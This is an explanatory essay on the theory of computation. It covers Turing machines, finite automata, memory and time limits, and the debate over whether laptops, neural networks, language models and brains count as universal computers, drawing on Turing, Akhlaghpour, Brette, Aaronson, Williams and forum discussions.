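# Finite machines and universal computation: how limits on memory and time shape computers, neural networks and brains

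## Turing machines, finite automata and what memory adds

The theory of computation studies which problems a machine can solve by following fixed rules, and how much memory and time it needs to solve them. Its central model is the Turing machine, which follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape that can always be extended. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can produce the same output as any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine and its input. This is why one computer can run both a spreadsheet and a chess program. The model requires unlimited memory, but laptops, neural networks and brains all have finite memory, precision and time, so none of them strictly meets the definition. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and even about whether a real computer counts as universal.

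### The Turing machine and the universal machine

Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person doing sums on squared paper. He replaced the person with a device that is always in one of a finite number of conditions, which textbooks now call states, and the paper with a tape of squares, each blank or bearing a single symbol. The device scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it shifts one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Alonzo Church named these devices Turing machines a year later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*.

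Turing's first example machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, on alternate squares. It cycles through four states. In state 1 it prints a 0 and moves right, in state 2 it only moves right, in state 3 it prints a 1 and moves right, and in state 4 it only moves right.

*Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides by Bun and Poremba (2026), describes a machine that checks whether the number of 0s on its tape is a power of two. The head sweeps from left to right, crossing off every other 0, then returns to the left end and sweeps again. If only one 0 remains, the machine accepts. If it finds an odd number larger than one, it rejects. It accepts eight 0s, which become four, then two, then one, and rejects six, which become three. The machine records all its progress in the marks on the tape and never keeps a count.

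A Turing machine's memory is unbounded in the sense that its tape always has another blank square further along, and the rules stay the same when the machine reaches it. Only finitely many squares bear a symbol at any moment, so the machine never stores an infinite amount of information.

To design a universal machine, Turing first described machines as text. He wrote state number *i* as a D followed by *i* As, and symbol number *j* as a D followed by *j* Cs, with the blank as a bare D. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. Replacing each letter, and each semicolon between rules, with a digit turns the whole 0101 machine into a single 47-digit number. The universal machine takes such a description on its tape as ordinary input, looks up the rule that applies, carries it out, and repeats.

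A universal Turing machine has a fixed set of states, yet it can imitate machines with far more states because it stores the imitated machine's current state on tape. *Church's thesis and the universal Turing machine* (Hadzilacos, 2024) describes a version with three tapes. One holds the imitated machine's description and input, another holds the contents of its tape, and the third holds its current state as a string of bits. A machine with a thousand states needs only ten bits on that third tape. The universal machine can be very small. Marvin Minsky found one in 1962 with seven states and four symbols, according to Princeton University's course page *Universality*.

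Even so, there are tasks no Turing machine can do. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever. Suppose some machine D could. Then we could build a machine H that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using D to pick out the ones that describe machines that print forever. H computes and prints the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. Every stage comes to an end, so H prints forever too and must itself be one of these machines, say the fortieth. When H reaches its own number, it has to print the fortieth digit of its own output, and its only method is to run itself up to the fortieth digit, which leads back to the same point. H therefore never prints that digit, which contradicts the conclusion that it prints forever, so D cannot exist. Turing then used this result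 to show that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0.

### Machines with less memory

A Turing machine without its tape is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads its input once, one symbol at a time, changes state at each symbol, and accepts or rejects the input depending on its final state. According to course material at Chalmers, the Swedish technical university, a Turing machine whose head can move in only one direction is also a finite automaton, because it can never return to anything it has written.

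Finite automata can do quite a lot. *Finite-State Machines* (Erickson, 2025) opens with one that checks whether a binary number is a multiple of 5. It needs only five states, one for each possible remainder, however long the number is. Appending a digit to a binary number doubles the number and adds the digit, so the new remainder is (2 × old remainder + digit) mod 5. For the input 1010, which is ten, the remainders are 1, 2, 0, 0, and the machine accepts because the last one is 0.

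Other patterns are out of reach. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, use the example of a run of As followed by an equally long run of Bs. No finite automaton can pick out exactly these strings, since it would have to hold the number of As, and that number has no upper limit. A stack solves the problem. It works like a pile of cafeteria trays, where only the top one is within reach. The machine puts a tray on the pile for each A and takes one off for each B, and accepts if the trays and the Bs run out together. This is a pushdown automaton. It fails if there is a third run, of Cs, that must also have the same length: by the time the first C arrives, the machine has emptied the pile in checking the Bs. (The full proof, which has to cover every other way of using the pile, takes more work.)

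A second stack removes the limit. Princeton University lists a finite automaton with two stacks among the models equivalent to a Turing machine. One stack can hold everything to the left of the tape head and the other everything to the right, so moving the head means moving a symbol from one stack to the other.

A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine that may use only the squares its input occupies, which makes it more powerful than a machine with a single stack but less powerful than one with unlimited tape. It can recognize the three equal runs by crossing off one A, one B and one C on each sweep. The power-of-two machine is also a linear bounded automaton, since it uses no extra squares. But no linear bounded automaton can accept exactly the descriptions of those linear bounded automata that don't accept their own descriptions. If one did, it would accept its own description precisely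 when it doesn't accept it. A Turing machine with extra tape can do this by simulating each automaton, at least where the rules leave no choice of move. On *n* squares, an automaton with *q* states and *g* symbols has at most *q* × *n* × *g*ⁿ different arrangements of state, head position and tape. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated an arrangement and will loop forever, so the Turing machine can stop the simulation and conclude that the automaton doesn't accept.

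| Machine | Memory | A task it can do | A task it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | Its current state | Pick out binary multiples of 5 | Match As with equally many Bs |
| Pushdown automaton | A state and one stack | Match As with equally many Bs | Match equal runs of As, Bs and Cs |
| Linear bounded automaton | A state and a tape as long as the input | Match equal runs of As, Bs and Cs | Pick out machines of its own kind that don't accept their own descriptions |
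| Turing machine | A state and an unbounded tape | Multiply numbers of any length | Tell whether any given machine ever prints a 0 |

### Why a fixed memory fails

A machine with *k* bits of memory has at most 2ᵏ possible states, so it is a finite automaton. In *DFA philosophy*, Har-Peled (2020) applies this to programs, arguing that any program that uses an amount of memory fixed in advance is a finite automaton. Even one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, allows up to 2⁸¹⁹² states. That number has 2,467 digits, while Har-Peled puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10⁸².

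In a task that looks simple, the machine reads a string of bits once, from left to right, and must determine whether the second half mirrors the first, as in 010010.

1. There are 2ᵏ⁺¹ different strings of *k* + 1 bits, twice as many as the machine has states. So at least two of them, *x* and *y*, leave the machine in the same state.
2. The state is all the memory there is. Whatever comes next, the machine will do the same thing after *x* as after *y*.
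3. Let the next symbols be *x* written backwards. After *x*, this completes a mirrored string, and the correct answer is yes. After *y*, the correct answer is no, because *y* differs from *x* somewhere and the two halves disagree at that place.
4. The machine gives the same answer both times, so it is wrong once.

With two bits of memory, for instance, a machine has four states, but there are eight strings of three bits. If 010 and 011 leave it in the same state, it must give 010010 and 011010 the same answer, though only 010010 is mirrored.

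The proof also shows that a machine with *k* bits of memory makes a mistake on some string of 2*k* + 2 bits, and possibly on shorter ones. For one kilobyte of memory, that length is 16,386 bits. For any one length, some finite automaton can recognize the mirrored strings, because it can have enough states to store the first half. But no single finite automaton works for every length. Erickson proves this slightly differently, with the strings 01, 001, 0001 and so on. For any two of them, some ending makes one a mirrored string but not the other, so each string needs its own state, and a finite automaton doesn't have infinitely many.

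A finite automaton whose head can move both ways but cannot write still fails, even though it can go back to either end of the input. The proof is longer than for a machine that makes a single pass. If the machine can also write on its input, it can cross off matching symbols from the two ends until none are left.

### Adding and multiplying

Arithmetic gives the cleanest contrast. Take two binary numbers, one above the other, and read them column by column from the lowest digit, as children learn to do. A finite automaton can add them with two states, carry 0 and carry 1:

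| State | Column holds no 1s | Column holds one 1 | Column holds two 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry 0 | Write 0, carry 0 | Write 1, carry 0 | Write 0, carry 1 |
| Carry 1 | Write 1, carry 0 | Write 0, carry 1 | Write 1, carry 1 |

To add 6 and 3 (0110 + 0011), the machine writes 1, 0, 0, 1 from the lowest digit up, giving 1001, or 9. It can also write a carry left over after the last column. In the version from DevPath's *computer arithmetic*, each state is labelled with its carry bit, and the machine outputs the label of the state in which it halts. Two states are enough for numbers of any length because the columns already added affect the rest of the sum only through the carry bit.

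Multiplication requires remembering far more about the earlier columns than one bit can record. In a newsgroup post, *Turing Machines vs. Real-World Computers*, Dubuque (1997) points out that a finite-state machine can add arbitrary integers but can't even square them. The post cites a textbook exercise for the proof, which is short enough to give here.

No finite automaton can multiply numbers of every length if it reads them as the adder does and writes one digit of the product per column, with extra columns of 0s after the numbers end. Suppose the machine has *s* states and both numbers are 2ⁿ, a 1 followed by *n* 0s. Starting from the lowest digit, the machine reads *n* columns of 0s, then one column with two 1s, and after that only 0s. The product is 2²ⁿ, so after the column of 1s it must write *n* − 1 more 0s and then a 1. While the input stays the same, each state always leads to the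 same next state, so within *s* steps the machine must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats a loop. If *n* is larger than *s*, the loop begins before the machine should write the 1. Either it writes only 0s in the loop and never writes the 1, or the loop includes a 1 and the machine has already written it too early. A machine with *s* states therefore cannot correctly square 2ˢ⁺¹, and it may fail on smaller numbers too.

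Checking a product that somebody else supplies is no easier. The machine reads three rows, the two numbers and the proposed answer, and the mirror argument applies again. Among the first *s* + 1 values of *n*, two must leave the machine in the same state just after the column with two 1s, and the ending that makes the answer correct for one of them makes it wrong for the other.

More generally, Minsky and Papert (1966), in *Unrecognizable Sets of Numbers*, found that if a finite automaton can recognise a set of binary numbers, the count of members below *n* can grow with *n* only in certain restricted ways. Many familiar sets don't grow in any of these ways, so no finite automaton can recognise them.

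A computer that stores numbers in a fixed number of digits can get large products wrong. The blog post *computers cant multiply* (2026) works through an example from the programmer Mark Dominus, whose machine multiplied 4,000,000,000 by itself and returned 1,983,905,792. The correct product is 16 followed by eighteen 0s. The machine used 32-bit arithmetic, so it kept only the remainder after dividing the product by 2³². It gave no warning. A number type that uses more memory as the number grows returned the correct answer.

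### Why no finite automaton is universal

No finite automaton can imitate every Turing machine, or even every other finite automaton. A universal finite automaton would have to take a description of any other finite automaton, followed by an input, and give the answer the other would give. Hadzilacos notes that finite automata and pushdown automata lack the universality of Turing machines. For finite automata, the proof uses only the idea of a state.

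Suppose an automaton U with *s* states is meant to be universal, so that it can simulate any automaton M when given a description of M followed by M's input. After reading the description, U is in one of its *s* states, and that state is all it retains about M. It then reads M's input using the same *s* states, so it acts as an automaton with at most *s* states and a starting state set by the description. If M's task needs *s* + 1 states, U cannot simulate M.

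For every *s*, one such task is to accept exactly the strings whose length is a multiple of *s* + 1. Strings of different lengths from 0 to *s* need different states, because adding the same ending to two of them can bring the longer to length *s* + 1 and leave the other short. Erickson similarly proves that no automaton with fewer than five states can recognise multiples of 5. A four-state U would therefore give wrong answers even if it were given a perfect description of Erickson's five-state machine.

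Rearranging the input doesn't help. If M's input comes before its description, then among any more than *s* inputs, two must leave U in the same state, so it treats them alike even though some M distinguishes them. Repeating the description before every symbol also fails, because U is still in one of *s* states between repetitions.

Surprisingly little extra memory is enough to change the result. A linear bounded automaton can imitate every finite automaton M because its tape holds both M's description and the input, and it can mark M's current state in the description as it runs. The finite automaton U has no such tape, so it can keep track of M's state only through its own states.

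### Time, space and precision

Besides asking whether a machine can do a task at all, computer scientists ask how much time and space the task takes. Time is the number of steps in a computation, and space is the number of memory cells it uses, both as functions of the length of the input. The two-state adder takes *n* steps for *n* columns, and its memory doesn't grow. The power-of-two machine uses *n* squares and makes about log₂ *n* sweeps, so its time is roughly proportional to *n* log *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² operations on single digits, and *computers cant multiply* reports that the fastest known methods take about *n* log *n*. Hierarchy theorems address whether a little more time or space always makes new tasks possible.

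Precision is the number of bits a network uses to store each of its internal values. It is a form of memory, because more bits give the network more possible states. A value with *p* bits can take 2ᵖ settings, and *N* such values together can take 2ᴺᵖ. A value with unlimited digits could hold the entire contents of a Turing machine's tape.

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function, for example one that outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In a feedforward network, values pass once through a fixed series of layers. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, proves that such a network can imitate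 a finite automaton exactly by carrying out its state changes layer by layer, so longer inputs need more layers. A recurrent network does not need extra layers for longer inputs because it feeds its own values back into itself at each new symbol, and these values serve as its state. Fitch and Friederici note that surprisingly simple recurrent networks can in principle equal a Turing machine, a result that relies on values of unlimited precision.

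A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate tokens that the model writes before its answer. Each token adds another pass through the network and can be read in later passes, so a chain of thought provides both extra steps and a place to store partial results. When the text is longer than the context window, software called the context manager must choose which tokens the model gets.

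Working memory is the small amount of information that a person (or a model) can keep available and use during a task. Most people can multiply 47 by 68 on paper. Doing it in their heads is much harder, though the rules are the same, because they have to remember the partial products while they work out the next ones. Other items in memory can compete with the one that is needed, and psychologists call the resulting loss of accuracy interference. Turing built similar limits into his machine. He justified its finite number of states by the fact that "the human memory is necessarily limited", and noted that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A person has to compare them digit by digit, perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil, and Turing's machine makes such marks on its tape.

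## The view that a finite computer is a universal machine short of memory

Every laptop has a fixed number of possible states, which makes it a finite automaton. Many computer scientists still call laptops universal, because they think a laptop already has the rules of a universal machine and lacks only memory, which someone could add without changing them. The argument goes back to Turing, who described a person calculating as a finite mind with an unlimited supply of paper.

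### A finite mind with unlimited paper

Turing defended his machine in 1936 by analysing what a person does while calculating. At any moment, the symbols in view and the person's "state of mind" determine the next step. The person can see at most B squares at once and has to look again to see more. Each new square must lie within a fixed distance L of one already in view. In one simple step, the person changes a single symbol or looks at a different square, and perhaps enters a new state of mind.

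Turing assumed a finite number of states of mind because, among infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. He limited the number of different symbols for the same reason. He thought neither limit mattered much. A person who runs out of symbols can write longer strings of them, as we do with numbers above 9, and one who would need a more complicated state of mind can write more on the paper instead. A machine with one state for each state of mind can do all the person's work.

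In another version of the argument, the person does one step of the calculation, writes a note explaining how to continue, then goes away and forgets it. When he comes back, he reads the note, does one more step and writes the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, so even somebody who remembers nothing between sittings can finish the calculation. Turing conceded that arguments like these are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". They place no limits on the paper, only on the person.

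In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a human computer who follows a book of rules and has unlimited paper. In a digital computer, the store replaces both the paper and the book. He wrote that most real computers have only a finite store, but he saw "no theoretical difficulty" in an unlimited one, since we can imagine adding more as required.

Turing still called digital computers universal. He claimed that one computer, with enough storage, enough speed and the right program, can mimic any machine that jumps between a finite number of distinct states. An example is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one a second, unless a lever stops it. A computer can mimic the wheel by storing a table with six entries, one for each combination of position and lever setting, and looking up the next position. Mimicking a machine with more states takes more storage.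 Turing's claim is consistent with the proof that no finite automaton is universal, because that proof keeps the automaton's size fixed, while Turing let the computer grow to suit the task.

### Limits in the description and limits in the supplies

Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, a neuroscientist at Rockefeller University, has turned this idea into a criterion. Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, uses the word "descriptor" for whatever determines which problem a system solves. A computer's descriptor is its program. A neural network's descriptor consists of its units, connections and weights. He argues that a system can be universal only if its descriptor sets no limit on its memory, so that it can take up more memory after it has received its input. (The condition is necessary but not sufficient.)

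A circuit of logic gates has no memory, and its descriptor fixes the length of its input. A circuit that finds the remainder when a ten-digit number is divided by 7 can't do the same for an eleven-digit number, which needs a different circuit. A finite automaton with seven states can do this for numbers of any length. But no finite automaton can check every string of opening and closing brackets for balance, or match any number of As with Bs, because its table of states limits how high it can count.

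A short program can check whether a string of brackets is balanced by using a counter. It adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket, and the string is balanced if the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. As the counter grows, the program uses more digits to store it. Any particular laptop will eventually run out of memory, but the program itself sets no limit on the counter.

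An obvious objection is that physics limits the laptop's memory anyway. Akhlaghpour replies that finite automata are an abstraction too, in a blog post that Noosphere89 (2025) quotes at length in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* on the online forum LessWrong. The seven-state machine handles numbers of any length only if its power never fails, and no real device has unlimited energy. If we still call a real device a finite automaton, we have no good reason to refuse the name "Turing machine" to a device that can add memory as it needs it. In both cases the limit comes from the supply of energy or memory. This comparison is the best argument for the view, because it shows that calling a laptop a finite automaton is also an idealization.

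A standard neural network fails Akhlaghpour's test because its fixed number of units is part of its descriptor. He therefore doubts that such networks are universal, and suspects that living cells have some other memory that can be extended. Language models can get around this limit by writing out a chain of thought. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, start from the known result that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in this way do whatever a Turing machine can while its own size in bits stays constant.

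### Eighteen rules or 2¹⁰⁰ states

The universal-machine description is also far shorter. For the mirrored strings, such as 010010, a Turing machine can erase matching symbols from the two ends with only six states: one to erase the leftmost symbol, two to move right while storing whether that symbol was a 0 or a 1, two to check the symbol at the right end, and one to move back. With three symbols (0, 1 and blank), the full table has 18 rows, and it works for strings of any length.

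A finite automaton that reads the string once needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, to handle strings of 200 bits. For strings of 202 bits, the minimum doubles and someone has to write a new transition table.

Turing gave the example of the computer then running at Manchester. It could store about 165,000 bits, roughly 20 kilobytes, so it had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with some 50,000 digits. He compared it with a human computer who has 100 sheets of paper, each with room for 1,500 digits. Those sheets have 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, about as many as the possible joint states of three Manchester machines. Adding a 101st sheet multiplies that number by 10¹⁵⁰⁰ without changing the book of rules the human computer follows.

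The book can be short because the computer obeys the same instructions repeatedly. Turing gives the example of a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning to see if her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day or put up one notice in the hall.

All of this is consistent with the laptop being a finite automaton. We can describe an automaton exactly without writing out its full table, for example as "these 18 rules, on a tape of 200 squares". The useful fact is that the 18 rules stay the same however many squares the tape has.

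### Brains with pencil and paper

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap extended this reasoning to people in 2022. They define a computer as "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function". A person with pencil and paper can in theory carry out any program, given enough time and energy. Without the paper, the person is also limited by memory, but so is a laptop. They conclude that brains are literally computers, as computer scientists use the word. They add that some artificial networks are universal in theory, and that real neural circuits can probably do whatever artificial networks can.

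They move too quickly from the person with paper to the person without it. A person with paper has fixed rules in the head and extendable memory outside it, but a person without paper is a universal machine short of memory only if the brain's own memory can grow while its rules stay the same. A laptop's program can leave the amount of memory open because engineers designed it that way. Nobody has shown this for a brain, which is why Akhlaghpour, who agrees that laptops are universal, doesn't say the same of networks of neurons.

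The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the definition itself in *Brains as Computers* (2022), arguing that the words "can in theory" contain an unstated requirement that a computer be programmable. Given an infinite pile of electronic components, someone could in theory wire a circuit to compute any computable function. The pile still isn't a computer, because it has no machinery to build the circuit from a user's instructions. Likewise, an observer might be able to rewire a cat's brain so that the cat played chess, but the cat can't rewire its own brain that way.

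With the pile, you choose the function and then build a machine for it, whereas a universal machine must already exist and run any program it is given. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simple on-off units can compute any logical function. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, Brette makes the same objection to this result, because somebody has to reset the connections for each function.

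The objection has less force against the pencil-and-paper argument, because a person who follows a book of rules is a single system that takes programs as input. In 2022 Brette more or less accepted this, writing that an educated person who carries out long multiplication might "literally and trivially" be a computer, though a brain, a cat or a young child is not. In the later excerpt he says that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer, because they aren't programmable. But he defines a system as programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way, and Turing's human computer fits that definition.

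Brette is more convincing when he questions whether the argument extends to the rest of the mind. People can multiply by following a procedure step by step, but this doesn't show that they see or make decisions in the same way.

### Competence and performance

Linguists have a similar argument about grammar. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual speech. He treated limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue as limits on performance and kept them out of the rules of grammar.

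In English, we can put one noun phrase inside another, so that "the man" becomes "the man the dog bit". The result is also a noun phrase, so we can do it again: "The key the man the dog bit dropped was mine." Each round adds a noun and a verb, and the nouns and verbs have to match up, like a run of As followed by equally many Bs. The rule has no maximum depth, but most listeners lose track at about the depth of this example.

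Chomsky describes these listeners as having a single rule for nesting and limited memory. This is simpler than describing them as a finite automaton with separate rules for no nesting, one level and two levels, and none for three. It also explains why the sentences people fail on have the same form as the ones they understand, and it fits the fact that writing helps. A reader with a pencil can work out who dropped the key by pairing off the nouns and verbs, without learning new grammar.

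The case is weaker than the one for computers, because linguists can't read the grammar in a speaker's head the way an engineer can read a program and check that it contains no maximum depth. They have to infer from behaviour which limits belong to the rules and which to memory, and an automaton with a built-in maximum could behave in much the same way. Giving the reader a pencil doesn't settle the matter either, because the reader may be using a different method on paper, such as matching brackets.

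### What happens when the machine grows

Noosphere89's post drew objections from two other forum users, jbash and β-redex. One of jbash's examples is the 6502, a processor in many home computers of the late 1970s and 1980s. It identifies each memory location by a 16-bit address, so it can distinguish only 2¹⁶ locations, or 64 kilobytes. Newer processors have longer addresses, but every chip has a limited number of address wires. If this argument is right, the limit is in the machine's description after all, and a real processor fails Akhlaghpour's test.

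Noosphere89 replies that fixed sizes are a choice engineers make for speed, and that programming languages such as Lisp don't have them. jbash agrees about Lisp as an abstract language, but on a real computer, a Lisp program that keeps adding items to a list will eventually run out of memory and crash.

A better answer to the point about addresses is that a machine can use memory without numbering it, as a Turing machine does. Suppose we connect a 6502 to a tape drive, and an operator keeps the spare reels in two piles, one for the reels before the current one and one for those after it. The program only has to request the next or previous reel. Its rules fit in the 64 kilobytes, and it can run unchanged on ten reels or ten million. As jbash points out about adding a tape, there will still be only so much of it, but that limit comes from the supply of tape rather than the address wires.

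Whether extra memory helps therefore depends on the program as well as the machine. The 32-bit program that got the square of 4,000,000,000 wrong would give the same wrong answer on a computer with a thousand times the memory, because the limit comes from its number format. A program whose numbers can grow could use the extra memory to compute larger products.

The remaining objection is that matter and time are finite. β-redex notes that a computer with *n* bits must halt or start looping within 2ⁿ steps, and that even a memory with one bit for every atom in the observable universe would be finite. Noosphere89 accepts that, if there is a maximum number of atoms, we could redescribe a computer as a finite automaton. But the software would then work for only one memory size, so we would have to replace it whenever the size changed.

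By this stage Noosphere89 and jbash no longer disagree about what any particular computer can do. Every computer fails on some inputs, and many programs would succeed on those inputs if they had more memory. They still disagree about whether "universal" should describe the physical computer or its design, which Noosphere89 calls "basically a definitional dispute". The standard definition supports jbash, since a Turing machine never runs out of tape. Princeton's *5.3 Universality* avoids the problem by stating that the programming language Java is equivalent to a Turing machine if its storage is extensible, and that otherwise the Turing machine is strictly more powerful.

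We can test what a machine does with more memory by adding the memory, leaving the program alone and seeing whether it now handles longer inputs. The bracket-counting program will, but the 32-bit multiplication won't. jbash doubts that this matters much, because we can't keep adding memory for ever, and thinks a useful meaning of "can" has to take into account the resources a computation needs. Cryptographers already use the word this way when they call a code secure if an attacker can't do enough operations to break it in the time available, even though a Turing machine with unlimited time could.

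## The view that limits on time and memory decide what a machine can do

People who hold this view think that what a machine can do depends on how much memory it has and how long it can run. They think we learn very little about a machine by calling it universal just because its rules would still work with more memory, since an old home computer and a supercomputer both meet that standard. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2011) points out that almost all the problems we want to solve are computable in Turing's sense. He is more interested in which of them a machine can solve with a reasonable amount of time and memory.

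### A person without paper

The physicist David Deutsch has said that the only hardware limits on a human brain are speed and memory, and that we can add to both. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) considers a person without any additions, as a closed system with definite inputs and outputs and no notebook. Such a person has neither the unlimited tape of a Turing machine nor the unlimited stack of a pushdown automaton, and so is a finite automaton, like a laptop.

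niplav accepts that a person with unlimited time, pens and paper could carry out any algorithm, provided the universe doesn't run out of computation, but doubts that this means much. In exactly the right surroundings, a tulip could also carry out any program, by growing in the right directions and knocking over the right objects. Somebody would have to arrange those surroundings very carefully, but somebody also has to put the person in a room with endless paper. niplav suspects that people have some weaker kind of generality that most other things lack, knows of no definition of it, and labels the whole post's confidence "unlikely".

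The tulip comparison doesn't quite work, because a person can read a new program and follow it, while the tulip needs new surroundings for each program, much like Brette's pile of electronic components. The argument about the closed system is sound, but it applies equally to a person, a tulip and a thermostat, so it can't explain why they differ. Aaronson makes the same complaint about the gap between finite and infinite, which he calls "serenely insensitive to distinctions that we actually care about". To find those distinctions, we have to count steps and memory cells.

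### Why more time solves more problems

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965) that machines with enough extra time can solve problems that no machine can solve with less. To prove this result, the time hierarchy theorem, they added a clock to a universal machine and made it output the opposite of the simulated machine's answer.

For example, we can show that a machine can solve some problems in *n*³ steps that no machine can solve in *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input. The proof uses a machine D, whose inputs are descriptions of machines, each followed by some number of 0s as padding.

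1. D measures the length *n* of its input and sets a clock to *n*³.
2. It reads the description of a machine M and runs M on the whole input, padding included. The clock counts D's own steps.
3. If M answers yes or no before time runs out, D gives the opposite answer. If time runs out, D answers no. Either way, D finishes in a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*³.
4. Now suppose that some machine F always gives the same answers as D but takes at most *n*² steps. D can imitate F in at most *k* × *n*² × log *n* steps, where *k* depends on F but not on the length of the input.
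5. For long enough inputs, *n*³ is larger than *k* × *n*² × log *n*. If *k* is 1,000, an input of 20,000 symbols is long enough. So we take F's description and add 0s until D has time to finish.
6. On that input, D gives the opposite of F's answer. But F was supposed to agree with D on every input, so F cannot exist.

The padding gives D time to finish without changing which machine it imitates. Hartmanis and Stearns used a slower method of imitation, so they needed the larger time limit to grow faster than the square of the smaller one. A year later, Stearns and Fred Hennie found the faster method used here.

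The same proof shows that machines can solve more problems in *n*⁴ steps than in *n*³, and more in 2ⁿ steps than in any fixed power of *n*. Some problems can therefore be solved, but not quickly on every input. One example is deciding whether a given machine halts within N steps, where N is written in ordinary digits. We can run the machine for N steps and see, but a 30-digit N may require about 10³⁰ steps, and no method avoids such exponential growth on all inputs.

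Stearns, Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved the corresponding result for memory, also in 1965. D marks off a number of cells and stops if M goes beyond them. Simulating M takes only a constant factor more cells than M uses, so increasing memory by more than a constant factor makes new problems solvable. M might loop forever inside its cells, but D can detect this by counting steps, as a Turing machine can when it simulates a linear bounded automaton.

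Both proofs depend on a machine that can imitate any other, so universality lets us prove that resources matter. The proofs also show why we can't rank two real machines by whether they are universal. Every computer in the hierarchy could be running the same universal program, with different limits on time and memory.

### Getting by with less memory

A machine that runs for *t* steps can write on at most about *t* cells, but it may not need that many. In 1975, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that about *t*/log *t* cells are enough. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced this to about √(*t* log *t*). For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is 25 billion cells and the new one is about 6 million.

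Williams divides the computation into blocks of *b* steps. To work out what happens in one block, we need only the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the latest contents of the few stretches of tape that the machine visits during this one. Those contents come from earlier blocks, which depend on still earlier ones. These dependencies form a tree with the final answer at the top and about *t*/*b* levels below it.

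Evaluating the tree one branch at a time, with about *b* bits of partial results kept at each of its *t*/*b* levels, takes about *t* bits, which saves no memory. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a method that needs about *b* bits once, plus only about log *b* bits for each level. It adds new values into memory that still holds other partial results, then subtracts them later. The total is about *b* + (*t*/*b*) × log *b*, which is smallest when *b* is near the square root of *t* log *t*. For a trillion steps, the blocks are about 6 million steps long and the tree has about 160,000 levels.

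The method saves memory but takes more time, because it may recompute the same block repeatedly. The theorem covers only machines with tapes. Real computers can jump straight to any address, and Williams could extend the result to them only where the sequence of addresses is easy to work out in advance. For single-tape machines, a square-root bound goes back to 1968, and Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists a new result that lowers it to the two-fifths power of *t*.

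Williams's theorem also shows that a machine can solve more problems with *n* cells of memory than with *n* steps, because some problems that need only *n* cells take nearly *n*² steps. Suppose every problem solvable in *n* cells were also solvable in *n*^1.8 steps. By the theorem, each would then need only about *n*^0.9 cells, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The space hierarchy theorem rules this out, because *n* cells can solve problems that so few cells can't. The same argument works for any exponent below 2. Most theorists believe that some of these problems take more steps than any fixed power of *n*, but nobody has proved it.

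### What physics allows

Physics limits both time and memory. Jacob Bekenstein found in 1981 that a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a 1.5-kilogram brain in a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, with all its mass counted as energy, the limit is about 2.7 × 10⁴² bits. Brains store far less than that, but niplav's argument depends on the limit being finite.

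Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information. Aaronson cites a limit of about 10¹²² bits for any process we could observe.

Quite small problems can exceed these limits. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables meets all of a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false". With 400 variables there are 2⁴⁰⁰ settings, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Even at one operation per setting, trying them all would take more than twice as many operations as the universe could have performed by Lloyd's estimate. Doubling the number of available operations would allow for one more variable. A machine that had tried 10¹⁸ settings a second since the Big Bang would have finished the search for at most 118 variables.

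This rules out one method, but there may be better ones. Lance Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that software can now often solve practical satisfiability problems. When a solver finds that a few choices contradict each other, it skips every setting that contains them, so it may check only a tiny fraction of the 2⁴⁰⁰ settings.

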